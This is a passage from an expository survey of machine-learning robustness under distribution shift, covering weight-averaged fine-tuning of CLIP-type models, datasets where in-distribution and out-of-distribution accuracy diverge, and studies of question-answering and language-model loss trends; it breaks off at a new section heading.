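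When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. When the two models disagree, the average usually matches the one with the more decisive outputs, which is the zero-shot model on most shifted test sets and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet. When fine-tuning changes the whole network, it is more surprising that averaging works, since the average of two networks trained from different random weights usually does no better than an untrained network. It apparently works here because the fine-tuned weights stay close enough to the original ones for accuracy to remain high along the straight line between them. Wortsman and colleagues say the exact reason is still unknown.

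Averaging also makes the result less dependent on the fine-tuning settings. In one comparison, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart but accuracies under shift up to 8 points apart, a difference that a developer who looked only at ImageNet accuracy would miss.

Published results vary in the same way. Three papers report 81–82% ImageNet accuracy for plain fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-B/16, but the fine-tuned model's accuracy on ImageNet-R is 52.4% in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, 65.6% in *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) and 71.3% in the comparison by Morelli and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues started with a random last layer, which may explain some of the difference. The loss from fine-tuning therefore depends on more than the pretrained model.

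### Tests on newer models

Newer models still lose robustness in fine-tuning. Morelli and colleagues tested SigLIP 2, a 2025 successor to CLIP-type models, on ImageNet and four shifted test sets. Plain fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy from 78.5% to 82.8% but lowered average accuracy under shift from 71.8% to 60.5%. WiSE-FT reached 84.8% on ImageNet and 72.8% under shift, where it beat the zero-shot model by only one point. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the gain over zero-shot was 4.9 points on the same test sets.

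Their own method limits which features can change during fine-tuning, and it reached 85.3% and 73.0% on SigLIP 2. On CLIP ViT-B/16, it averaged 64.6% under shift, but a plain penalty on any change in the picture's vector did almost as well, at 64.5%. Limiting the total change seems to matter more than choosing which features to protect. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) added a penalty that favours simpler functions to fine-tuning. This improved CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet and all five shifted test sets, and it also helped when combined with weight averaging.

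Averaging works less well when the zero-shot model is poor at the task. For the wildlife photos, Wortsman and colleagues reported a gain of 6.2 points on new cameras with their largest CLIP model. With the smaller ViT-B/16, Morelli and colleagues found that averaging lowered the score from 35.6 to 30.8 at α = 0.5, and the best α gave only 33.1.

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, studied fine-tuning on small datasets. They fine-tuned models on one of eight ImageNet variants, which included sketches, renditions and corrupted photographs, and tested them on the other seven. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over all eight choices of fine-tuning dataset. All of the models used the ViT-B/16 architecture and had also been trained on ImageNet before the experiment.

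| First pretraining data | Plain fine-tuning | LP-FT | WiSE-FT | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +1.3 | +2.3 | +3.6 | +0.7 |
| ImageNet-21k | −5.5 | −2.6 | +1.7 | −0.3 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | −38.0 | −36.9 | −18.1 | −2.0 |
| LAION, two billion pairs | −38.1 | −37.1 | −21.6 | −2.0 |

Before fine-tuning, the LAION model averaged 61.5% on the eight datasets, compared with 42.7% for the ImageNet model. Afterwards, the LAION model was about 20 points behind the ImageNet model. LP-FT barely helped, perhaps because these models already had a trained last layer. SigLIP 2, tested without the extra ImageNet training, lost 25.7 points with plain fine-tuning and 7.3 with WiSE-FT.

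These losses depended heavily on the training settings. With a different optimiser and a much lower learning rate, the LAION model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1, which would leave it at about 57%, still well above the ImageNet model's starting accuracy. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the strongest pretrained model is not always the best starting point for a specialised task. Their results support a narrower warning, that models pretrained on large datasets can lose far more accuracy when the fine-tuning data are scarce and the settings are unsuitable.

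Weight averaging has also worked outside image classification. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) reports that it significantly improved robots' performance on changed versions of a new task while preserving their general abilities. In language models, *OPDArena* (2026) found that moving fine-tuned weights partway back to their original values can keep much of the gain on the new task and recover OOD accuracy.

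### Whether only data helps

The success of these remedies contradicts the strong claim that only training data improves robustness. Wortsman and colleagues' fine-tuned and averaged models used the same data and had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but the averaged model was 8.3 points more accurate under shift. It was also 3.5 points more accurate under shift than the zero-shot model, so averaging did more than recover the accuracy lost in fine-tuning.

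The robustness methods that failed in the earlier comparisons mostly had to create robustness from a single training set. LP-FT and WiSE-FT start from a pretrained model and limit how much fine-tuning overwrites what it learned. Hwang and colleagues found that averaging also helped models pretrained only on ImageNet, so the pretraining data need not come from the open web. But even those models learned from two distributions, ImageNet and the fine-tuning dataset. None of these experiments shows that averaging would produce effective robustness in a model trained on only one distribution.

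## Datasets on which the linear trend fails

On some datasets, models with the same ID accuracy differ widely in OOD accuracy, and on others, models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. In both cases, high ID accuracy is poor evidence of robustness.

### Tumour slides from a new hospital

The clearest exception in the survey by Miller and colleagues was Camelyon17, where a model must decide whether a small square of lymph-node tissue contains breast cancer. They trained 461 models on slides from three hospitals and tested them on slides from another. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained large when they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs, so luck in a single run does not explain it.

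Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) cites traces of staining and sample collection as examples of spurious features that work at the training hospitals and may fail elsewhere. Such features could even raise ID test accuracy, because the 33,560 test squares come from the same 30 slides as the 302,436 training squares. A model that has learned the colouring of a particular slide can use it to classify test squares from that slide.

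The test set may also add to the spread. Its 85,054 squares come from only ten slides, and squares from the same slide look alike, so a model that does poorly on one slide can misclassify thousands of squares. Miller and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by building datasets from many altered copies of a few pictures. OOD accuracy varied much more when they did this to the test set than to the training set.

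They also tried two common remedies on Camelyon17. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread significantly but did not eliminate it.

The linear trend also failed for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 and for an earlier version of the wildlife photo dataset, which split the photos differently between the training and ID test sets. Whether the trend is linear depends on more than the type of shift, since every image corruption gave a more linear trend for ImageNet models than for CIFAR-10 models.

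### How the choice of models can hide a falling trend

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues found that ID and OOD accuracy can move in opposite directions on Camelyon17. They started from ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their original training. They froze all but the last layer of each network and retrained that layer with ten further seeds, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

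For nearly all of the ten networks, longer training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. The range of ID accuracies was narrow, however, so Teney and colleagues also trained classifiers that were deliberately unlike one another. They trained 24 copies of the last layer at a time and minimised

L = L_class + λ · Σ_{i<j} ∇g_i · ∇g_j

where L_class is the ordinary classification loss and ∇g_i is the gradient of classifier i's top output with respect to the features. The gradient records which features that classifier responds to. Two classifiers that respond to the same features have a large dot product, so the second term pushes the copies towards different features.

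These 24,000 classifiers covered a much wider range of accuracies. In several plots, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy and then fell, so the classifier with the highest ID accuracy was not the most accurate at the new hospital.

Teney and colleagues then showed how easily a survey could miss these falling trends. They kept only the ordinary classifiers that had trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot. The trends disappeared, and the points formed a vertical line because the classifiers had similar ID accuracies but very different OOD accuracies. Wenzel and colleagues had reported such vertical patterns but had never seen a systematic decline. Even a survey of many architectures can miss a decline, because different architectures often learn similar features and because the differences between networks can hide the trend within each one.

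The most visible declines come from an unusual training method that few developers would use, so they are weak evidence about how often higher ID accuracy comes with lower OOD accuracy in ordinary models. They do show that a developer who picks the classifier with the highest ID accuracy can miss others with higher OOD accuracy. This mistake is hard to avoid without data from the new hospital, since Teney and colleagues know of no reliable way to identify models with high OOD accuracy.

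They also found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets, where they used well-known training methods and measured accuracy after every pass over the training data. One task was to sort abstracts of scientific preprints into 172 categories, with test abstracts from a different period. Another was Waterbirds, the pictures of birds on mismatched backgrounds. The Waterbirds result is less surprising, because the dataset has a deliberate spurious correlation and its OOD accuracy is the accuracy on the worst group. Some of the methods also gave rare groups more weight in training, which tends to lower average accuracy.

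The relationship can also be curved. *Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang et al., 2023) compared models' accuracy on different groups within a dataset. Teney and colleagues summarise the result as a negative correlation for some models and a positive one for others, with a transition point between them. A straight line fitted to all the models would describe neither part of the curve well. Such a curve could arise if weak models gain accuracy mainly by learning a shortcut that fails for one group, while stronger models also learn features that work for all groups.

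### When a shift exposes a spurious correlation

A small invented example shows why reliance on a spurious correlation produces a rising trend under some shifts and a falling one under others. Suppose a classifier sees two features. One is a genuine sign of the class and the other is spurious. In training, each averages +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The shift leaves the genuine feature alone but changes the average of the spurious one to +m and −m. A linear classifier that gives weight 1 to the genuine feature and weight w to the spurious one then has accuracy

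Φ((1 + w·m) / √(1 + w²))

The table gives this accuracy in percent for three classifiers. Setting m = 1 gives ID accuracy.

| Weight on the spurious feature | ID (m = 1) | Slightly weaker (m = 0.8) | Much weaker (m = 0.2) | Reversed (m = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.5 | 91.0 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 67.3 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 80.2 | 50.0 |

When the spurious feature becomes only slightly weaker, the classifiers that use it most are still the most accurate, so ID and OOD accuracy rise together. The order of the classifiers by OOD accuracy reverses when the feature's correlation with the class reverses. It also reverses at m = 0.2, where the feature still points to the right class but is too weak to make up for the noise it adds.

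*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper, gives one such condition. A test is informative about spurious correlations if the shift reverses them or weakens them enough relative to the noise. Benchmarks with such a reversal do not have a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) turned this argument into necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose models that rely on spurious features. A shift that meets these conditions breaks the linear trend.

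The argument is compatible with the Gaussian theory of the linear trend. That theory assumed a shift in a random direction, which affects all classifiers about equally. A change in a spurious feature violates this assumption because some classifiers use that feature much more than others.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if its shifts do not expose the spurious correlations it is supposed to test. In the invented example, the classifier that ignores the spurious feature would come last on a benchmark with m = 0.8, although it is the only one that keeps its accuracy when the correlation reverses. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many images of collapsed lungs included a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it. A model that relies on the tube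 may do well at any hospital whose X-rays include treated patients, but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most still show accuracy on the line. This offers another explanation for why IRM and similar methods rarely beat standard training on DomainBed. If the spurious correlations remain useful in the test domain, discarding them cannot improve accuracy and may reduce it. The coloured digits fit this explanation, since they are the one DomainBed dataset where IRM could clearly do better and their spurious correlation changes between domains.

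A strong linear trend is evidence that a shift does not expose spurious correlations, but the trend can also fail for other reasons. For example, independent Gaussian noise breaks the trend on CIFAR-10 at least partly by changing the covariance of the images, without reversing any relation between a feature and the label. A benchmark with a missing or falling trend can therefore identify methods that avoid shortcuts only if spurious correlations cause that trend.

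Whether a benchmark is misspecified depends on its purpose too. If chest tubes will appear as often in the next hospital's X-rays as in the old ones, a test set that contains them gives a good estimate of accuracy there, but a poor estimate of what the model has learned about lungs. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend prioritizing benchmarks without accuracy on the line, and suggest building new ones around events that change the data naturally, such as a pandemic. They also advise against averaging results across datasets, because an average can hide a method's severe failure on one of them.

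### Falling trends inside a rising average

An average over one test set can hide the same kind of failure. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for groups of OOD examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. Their method, OODSelect, has these steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the ID data, and record which models label each OOD example correctly.
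2. Give each OOD example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1, and compute every model's weighted accuracy.
3. Adjust the weights to make the correlation between ID accuracy and weighted OOD accuracy as low as possible, while keeping the sum of the weights close to a chosen subset size S.

The third step minimises

corr(z_ID, z_OOD(s)) + λ · (S − Σ s_j)²

where z stands for accuracy on the probit scale and λ sets the penalty for missing the target size. The search uses only the record of right and wrong answers, with no information about what the examples show.

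The largest set of models, 4,200, was for the VLCS photographs. For chest X-rays, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four datasets to detect whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 when the models were tested on all of these X-rays, but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000 (77%).

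For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less than they affect the ordinary correlation. The last two columns give the ordinary correlation for subsets of the same size, chosen at random or by taking the examples that the most models got wrong.

| OOD data | Subset, as share of all examples | All examples | Selected subset | Selected subset, rank correlation | Random subset | Most-missed examples |
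|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | +0.28 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Terra Incognita | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| VLCS | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
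| PACS | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | +0.35 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

The chest X-ray row differs slightly from the figures above because the paper gives two correlations, −0.60 and −0.46, for subsets of 55,000 images. The negative correlation was stronger on smaller subsets, at −0.83 for 50,000 images and −0.99 for 30,000.

The strong correlations over all the Camelyon17 examples seem to contradict Miller and colleagues, who found no precise trend on this dataset. The two studies used different models, and a collection that includes some very poor models can have a high correlation even if the good models vary widely. The rank correlations over all examples were lower, at 0.81 for one hospital and 0.48 for the other.

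#### Does the selection create the result?

An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation might find one in any dataset. For example, two models tested on 1,000 pictures could both label the same 650 correctly, while the better model alone gets another 100 right and the weaker model alone gets another 50 right, for accuracies of 75% and 70%. If we remove the 100 pictures that only the better model gets right, we keep 90% of the pictures but reverse the models' order, because the better model's accuracy falls to 72.2% and the weaker model's rises to 77.8%.

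Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by using 60% of the models to select the examples, 20% to choose the settings of the search, and the remaining 20% to calculate the final correlations. If the selection had only exploited chance patterns in the first group's answers, the negative correlation should have vanished in the last group. They also ran a harder test in which the models used for selection and testing came from different architecture families. The correlations changed in strength, but the conclusions held.

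These tests show that some pictures are reliably harder for models with higher ID accuracy than for models with lower ID accuracy. That rules out the simplest theory of the linear trend, that models differ only in their level of a single skill. Under that theory, a more skilled model is more likely to be right about each picture, so no subset of pictures could reliably reverse the ranking of new models.

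The results on held-out models do not show how many such pictures there are, because a selected subset can include any number of pictures that all models get right, or that all get wrong, without changing which models do better on it. In the two-model example, the reversed subset has 900 pictures, but the weaker model does better on only 50 of them. The 77% figure for the chest X-rays is therefore not the share of patients for whom better models do worse. A correlation also measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far, so even a correlation of −0.99 could go with a small loss of accuracy.

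The random subsets show that using fewer examples was not enough to break the trend. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used the most-missed examples to check that OODSelect had not just found difficult or mislabelled pictures, but this comparison is less useful. In many of the smaller subsets of most-missed examples, the correlation is exactly zero, probably because no model got any of them right, and a set on which every model scores zero cannot show a trend. On Terra Incognita and VLCS, the most-missed examples also had negative correlations, which differed from those of the selected subsets by about one standard error at the sizes in the table. The difference was much clearer in smaller subsets, such as 1,000 Terra Incognita pictures, where the correlations were −0.77 and −0.24.

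The rank correlations confirm a reversal for the chest X-rays, CivilComments, Terra Incognita and VLCS, and more weakly for one Camelyon17 hospital. They are positive for the other hospital and for PACS, so a few extreme models may have produced the negative values there. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn that the PACS subset may be too small and noisy to be informative.

#### What the selected examples have in common

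Spurious correlations are only one possible cause of a reliable reversal. The selected Terra Incognita pictures include bobcats that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded ones include bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. This is consistent with a model that relies on daylight or on a typical view. But unfamiliar appearance in general does not produce the reversal. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues selected the OOD pictures farthest from the ID pictures, as measured by CLIP, the correlations were often positive.

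For the chest X-rays, medical records made it possible to compare the subset with the full set. The share of X-rays without a finding was almost the same (39% in the subset and 38% in the full set). "Pleural Other", which covers some conditions of the lining of the lungs, was more common in the subset (68% against 61%). The patients' sex and race and the presence of medical devices also differed significantly. These differences are modest given how much the subset's trend differs, and none of them shows which feature led the models to wrong predictions. For the other image datasets, AI-generated descriptions gave no consistent explanation.

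Differences in labelling could also reverse a trend. Suppose doctors at the training hospitals ignore a minor abnormality that the test hospital records as a finding. The more closely a model learns the training hospitals' practice, the more of these pictures it gets wrong by the test hospital's standard. The X-ray collections do have different annotation guidelines, so this could happen. The model would then fail to generalise, but not because of a spurious feature in the picture.

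Results from vision-language models provide some evidence that simple labelling mistakes do not explain the reversal. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested these models zero-shot on the selected examples and found strong positive correlations, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. If the labels were plainly wrong, better vision-language models should also have disagreed with them more often. The reversal therefore seems specific to models trained on the ID data, which is consistent with both learned shortcuts and learned labelling habits. These results do not show that vision-language models avoid spurious correlations in general, because the ID and OOD examples may be equally unfamiliar to them, or equally familiar if both were in their training data.

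A stronger test would hold out pictures as well as models. Researchers could describe what the selected examples have in common, collect new ones that fit the description, and check whether the trend still falls. Without such a test, the subsets are good evidence that an average can hide failures, but weaker evidence about what causes those failures. In the preprint, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues describe the positive correlation as "often an artifact" of combining different kinds of example. In the conference version, they write that it "can be" one, which is closer to what the experiments show.

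### Wrong labels and biased training data

Wrong training labels can reverse the trend even without a shortcut that predicts the class. *Accuracy on the wrong line* compares simulated datasets with and without wrong labels. Adding training examples raised ID accuracy in both cases, but with wrong labels it lowered OOD accuracy. In the surveys of image classifiers, more data from the original source had raised both accuracies.

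This is probably because a flexible model can fit a wrongly labelled example only by using irrelevant features that distinguish it from its correctly labelled neighbours. Those features may do little harm on ID data, where they vary as they did in training, but they can make many predictions wrong when a shift changes them. A larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to fit, so collecting more of the same data can make the problem worse.

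Wrong labels in the wildlife test data weakened the linear trend slightly but did not reverse it. Some of the labels describe a whole burst of frames, so an empty frame can be labeled with an animal that had just walked past. When Miller and colleagues removed frames likely to have this problem from their evaluation, R² rose by one or two percentage points.

Pretraining on broader data may not fix a failure caused by bias in the fine-tuning data. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry (2024) distinguish two reasons a fine-tuned model can fail. It may meet inputs unlike any in its fine-tuning data, or that data may contain a bias, such as a spurious correlation. They argue that, as a rule of thumb, pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs but not with biases.

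The feature-distortion argument of Kumar and colleagues helps to explain why a pretrained network can still rely on spurious features. A network can keep what it learned in pretraining about kinds of input that are missing from the fine-tuning data. But a spurious feature is present in those data and useful there, so fine-tuning teaches the network to rely on it, whatever the network learned before. In Waterbirds, for example, the background predicts the type of bird in almost every training picture, so even a network pretrained on millions of other photographs has a reason to use it.

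This suggests that broad pretraining and methods that target a known bias can complement each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on a very small dataset without the bias can give a more robust model than fine-tuning on a large, varied dataset with it.

Zero-shot CLIP avoids the biases of fine-tuning, but its web training data contain spurious correlations of their own. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test set called CounterAnimal to find them. They sorted photographs of each animal by background, then chose two backgrounds, such as snow and grass for polar bears, where a CLIP model was much less accurate on the second. Other CLIP models, with different designs and training data, also did worse on the unusual backgrounds, while ImageNet classifiers were less affected.

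CounterAnimal's backgrounds were chosen based on a CLIP model's failures, so the dataset is biased against CLIP much as ImageNet-A is biased against ImageNet classifiers. It therefore does not show that ImageNet classifiers are more robust in general. The drop also occurs in other CLIP models, which is better evidence that they learned similar associations from the web. Larger CLIP models and models trained on higher-quality data were less affected, so the choice of training data still matters, but training on a broad collection can replace one set of spurious correlations with another.

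## Evidence from language models

Researchers have found similar trends in language models. Early studies compared scores on familiar and unfamiliar test sets, as the image surveys did. More recent studies compare how well models predict different texts, and try to separate general ability from the effect of practice on tasks that resemble the test.

### Question answering

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) pairs Wikipedia passages with questions whose answers are phrases in the passage. Its main score, F1, measures the word overlap between a model's answer and a correct answer. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated the collection procedure with four sources of text and tested more than 100 models on the new test sets. Paid workers wrote the questions under nearly the same instructions each time,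 so the new sets differ mainly in their passages.

| Source of new passages | Average model drop (F1 points) | Slope of the line | R² | Human drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 1.19 | 0.90 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 1.36 | 0.89 | 3.0 |

The lines in the table were fitted to raw scores. On probit scales, R² for the Amazon reviews rose from 0.89 to 0.94. As with ImageNet, the results showed no sign of overfitting from years of tuning on the same test set.

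The researchers set the human scores themselves by answering about 1,000 questions from each set after practising on 500. They scored 92.4 on the new Wikipedia passages and 92.1 on the Amazon reviews, while XLNet, the top-ranked model, scored 92.3 and 81.7. Differences in answer type, sentence structure and the reasoning required explained little of the models' drops in score.

Miller, Krauth and colleagues also tested models trained on SQuAD and five other question-answering datasets. The best of these, Delphi, beat every model trained only on SQuAD on Reddit and Amazon. It was well above the line, but many of the others were close to the line. So adding training datasets could improve robustness but often did not, as in the experiments with mixtures of CLIP data.

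Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared older language models with pretrained transformers, the network design behind most current language models. They used seven datasets, varying the topic, style or source of the text between training and testing. On a task of judging how similar two sentences are, an older network's score fell by more than 35% when the text changed, while the transformer RoBERTa improved slightly.

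"Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness" compared the size of the drop from ID to OOD performance and did not fit a baseline, so higher ID accuracy could explain some of the transformers' advantage. It can't easily explain all of the advantage, because on one set of film reviews the models had similar ID accuracy and the transformers had the highest OOD accuracy. Larger versions of the same transformer did not have smaller drops. RoBERTa was more robust than BERT Large, an earlier transformer pretrained on less text. But the amount of text can't fully explain robustness either, because BERT learned from about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and was more robust than the GloVe models, which used word representations learned from about 840 billion.

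The transformers' advantage may also depend on clean data. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* and found that pretrained transformers were less robust than older models when some of the data were noisy.

The largest of these surveys, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022), covered more than 350 models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. It used SQuAD as the ID dataset and 15 other question-answering datasets as OOD tests. Fully fine-tuned models with different architectures followed the same trend, and model size did not correlate strongly with effective robustness. Two methods designed to improve robustness made no noticeable difference, nor did methods that fine-tune only a small share of the parameters.

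Models without fine-tuning were well above the trend. Some answered zero-shot, and others saw a few worked examples in the prompt (in-context learning). The best fine-tuned model scored more than ten points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, but the two scored about the same on the other datasets. Raising the number of fine-tuning examples from 16 to 1,024 lowered the effective robustness of GPT-type models, much as fine-tuning lowers CLIP's.

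Shi and colleagues' objection about CLIP also applies here, because a baseline fitted to SQuAD-trained models can make a model that never trained on SQuAD look more robust. The robustness advantage also varied by dataset. On SearchQA, which consists of quiz questions with search results as passages, only the two largest zero-shot and in-context models kept it.

### Plotting loss against loss

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) asked which parts of pretraining determine the trend. They plotted loss instead of accuracy. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct text, and they measured it on the correct answer to each benchmark question.

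A model can assign a steadily higher probability to the right answer and still choose a wrong one, so its accuracy stays at chance while its loss falls. In this study, the Mamba model never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, but its loss still followed a smooth curve. Language models also lack matched pairs of ID and OOD test sets like ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore compared losses on five general text collections and nine benchmarks.

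The curves have a form called a shifted power law:

L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the same model's losses on datasets x and y. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that this kind of model could reach on those datasets with unlimited size and training text from the same source. K and κ are fitted numbers that set the scale and the curvature. Moving E_y to the left and taking logarithms gives

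ln(L_y − E_y) ≈ ln K + κ · ln(L_x − E_x)

The avoidable parts of the two losses therefore fall on a straight line on logarithmic scales, much as accuracies do on probit scales. Suppose K = 1, κ = 0.5, E_x = 0.5 and E_y = 0.8. A model with a loss of 0.75 on x then has an expected loss of 0.8 + √0.25 = 1.3 on y. If further training lowers its loss on x to 0.66, its expected loss on y falls to 1.2.

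To estimate E_x and E_y, Mayilvahanan and colleagues first fitted a curve for each dataset that relates loss to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + ((A/N)^(α/β) + B/D)^β

As N and D grow, the second term shrinks towards zero, leaving E. The study used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, with 200 to 800 from each configuration. The power law generally fitted well, but less well for some models early in training, when losses were high.

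The baseline was Llama, a transformer, trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational content. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then retrained models from scratch with one of these changes:

- Pretraining data: C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, or a version of The Pile, a collection of curated datasets, without copyrighted text.
- Architecture: Mamba, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running summary instead of comparing each token with earlier ones.
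- Tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. For this comparison they measured loss per byte, since tokenisers divide the same text differently.
- Model size, from 59 million to 420 million parameters.
- Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, from 1,024 to 3,076 tokens.
- Optimiser settings, such as the learning rate.

Changing the pretraining data moved the curve far more than any other change did. The area between the baseline curve and the new one was 0.22 for the data and 0.01 or 0.02 for each of the other changes. Architecture and size can still affect how low a loss the model reaches for a given amount of compute. They move a model along the curve, as training time and sample size do for image classifiers.

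Individual models show the same pattern. The table gives losses (lower is better) for the largest Llama and Mamba models after about 8 billion training tokens.

| Model | Pretraining data | Five text collections, average | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | PIQA | Five benchmarks, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 | 5.27 | 5.06 | 3.01 | 3.94 | 3.88 |
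| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 5.73 | 5.26 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 4.04 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 | 6.34 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 4.75 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 6.25 | 5.63 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 4.78 |
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.41 | 4.51 | 6.07 | 5.58 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 4.70 |
| Llama | The Pile | 3.41 | 4.46 | 5.96 | 5.55 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 4.68 |

The Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on C4 predict general text about equally well, but their average benchmark losses differ by 0.87. The two architectures' average benchmark losses differ by at most 0.16 when they share training data.

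FineWeb-Edu was better for only some tasks. MMLU, which consists of exam questions on many subjects, accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the two Mamba models, and the two ARC sets of school science questions account for the rest. The C4 models did slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday situations. Educational web pages seem naturally suited to helping with exams. The best data source depends on the test, as it does for CLIP, so the result is stronger evidence that coverage matters than that diversity helps in general.

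The models trained for the controlled experiments had only up to about 420 million parameters. The study also included existing models with up to 20 billion parameters, and those with the same architecture and tokeniser but different pretraining data also fell on different curves, though the difference between The Pile and a version of it without duplicates was slight. Some existing models departed from the curves of the new ones, perhaps because those existing models use the same weights for input and output tokens. Loss on the correct answer also leaves out the probabilities of the wrong answers, which partly determine whether a model chooses correctly. The study covers only pretraining, whereas most people use models that developers have trained further.

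### Success on one shifted test and on another

If robustness were a general property, a model that did better than expected on one OOD test should also do better than expected on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models on small samples of either MNLI or SNLI and tested them on seven other datasets throughout training.

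OOD scores can rise together simply because a model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues fitted a curve f_d that predicts accuracy on OOD test d from ID accuracy. For each checkpoint t, they calculated how far the actual accuracy was from the prediction:

e_d(t) = acc_d(t) − f_d(acc_ID(t))

This is effective robustness, except that the baseline curve comes from checkpoints of the same model instead of a collection of other models. The partial correlation between two tests is the correlation between their values of e across checkpoints. A positive value means that a checkpoint with unexpectedly high accuracy on one test tends to have unexpectedly high accuracy on the other.

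The partial correlation between the same two tests could be strongly positive for one model and negative for another, and larger models did not show a clearer pattern. After fine-tuning on 128 SNLI examples, the largest OPT model had 76.8% accuracy on SciTail, a set based on science exams, but 49.7% on PAWS, which uses misleading paraphrases. The largest OLMo2 model had 60.7% on SciTail and 69.6% on PAWS. Their ID accuracies were similar, at 96.1% and 98.0%, so which model appeared more robust depended on the test.

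Some of the inconsistency may be noise. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on these tests, and several OPT models stayed within a few points of that on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS. When accuracy is this close to chance, changes during training may be mostly random, and so may their correlations with changes on other tests. Boglioni and colleagues also used only three training runs per setting and only one task, and they could not determine whether the models had seen the test sets in pretraining.

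### Practice for the test

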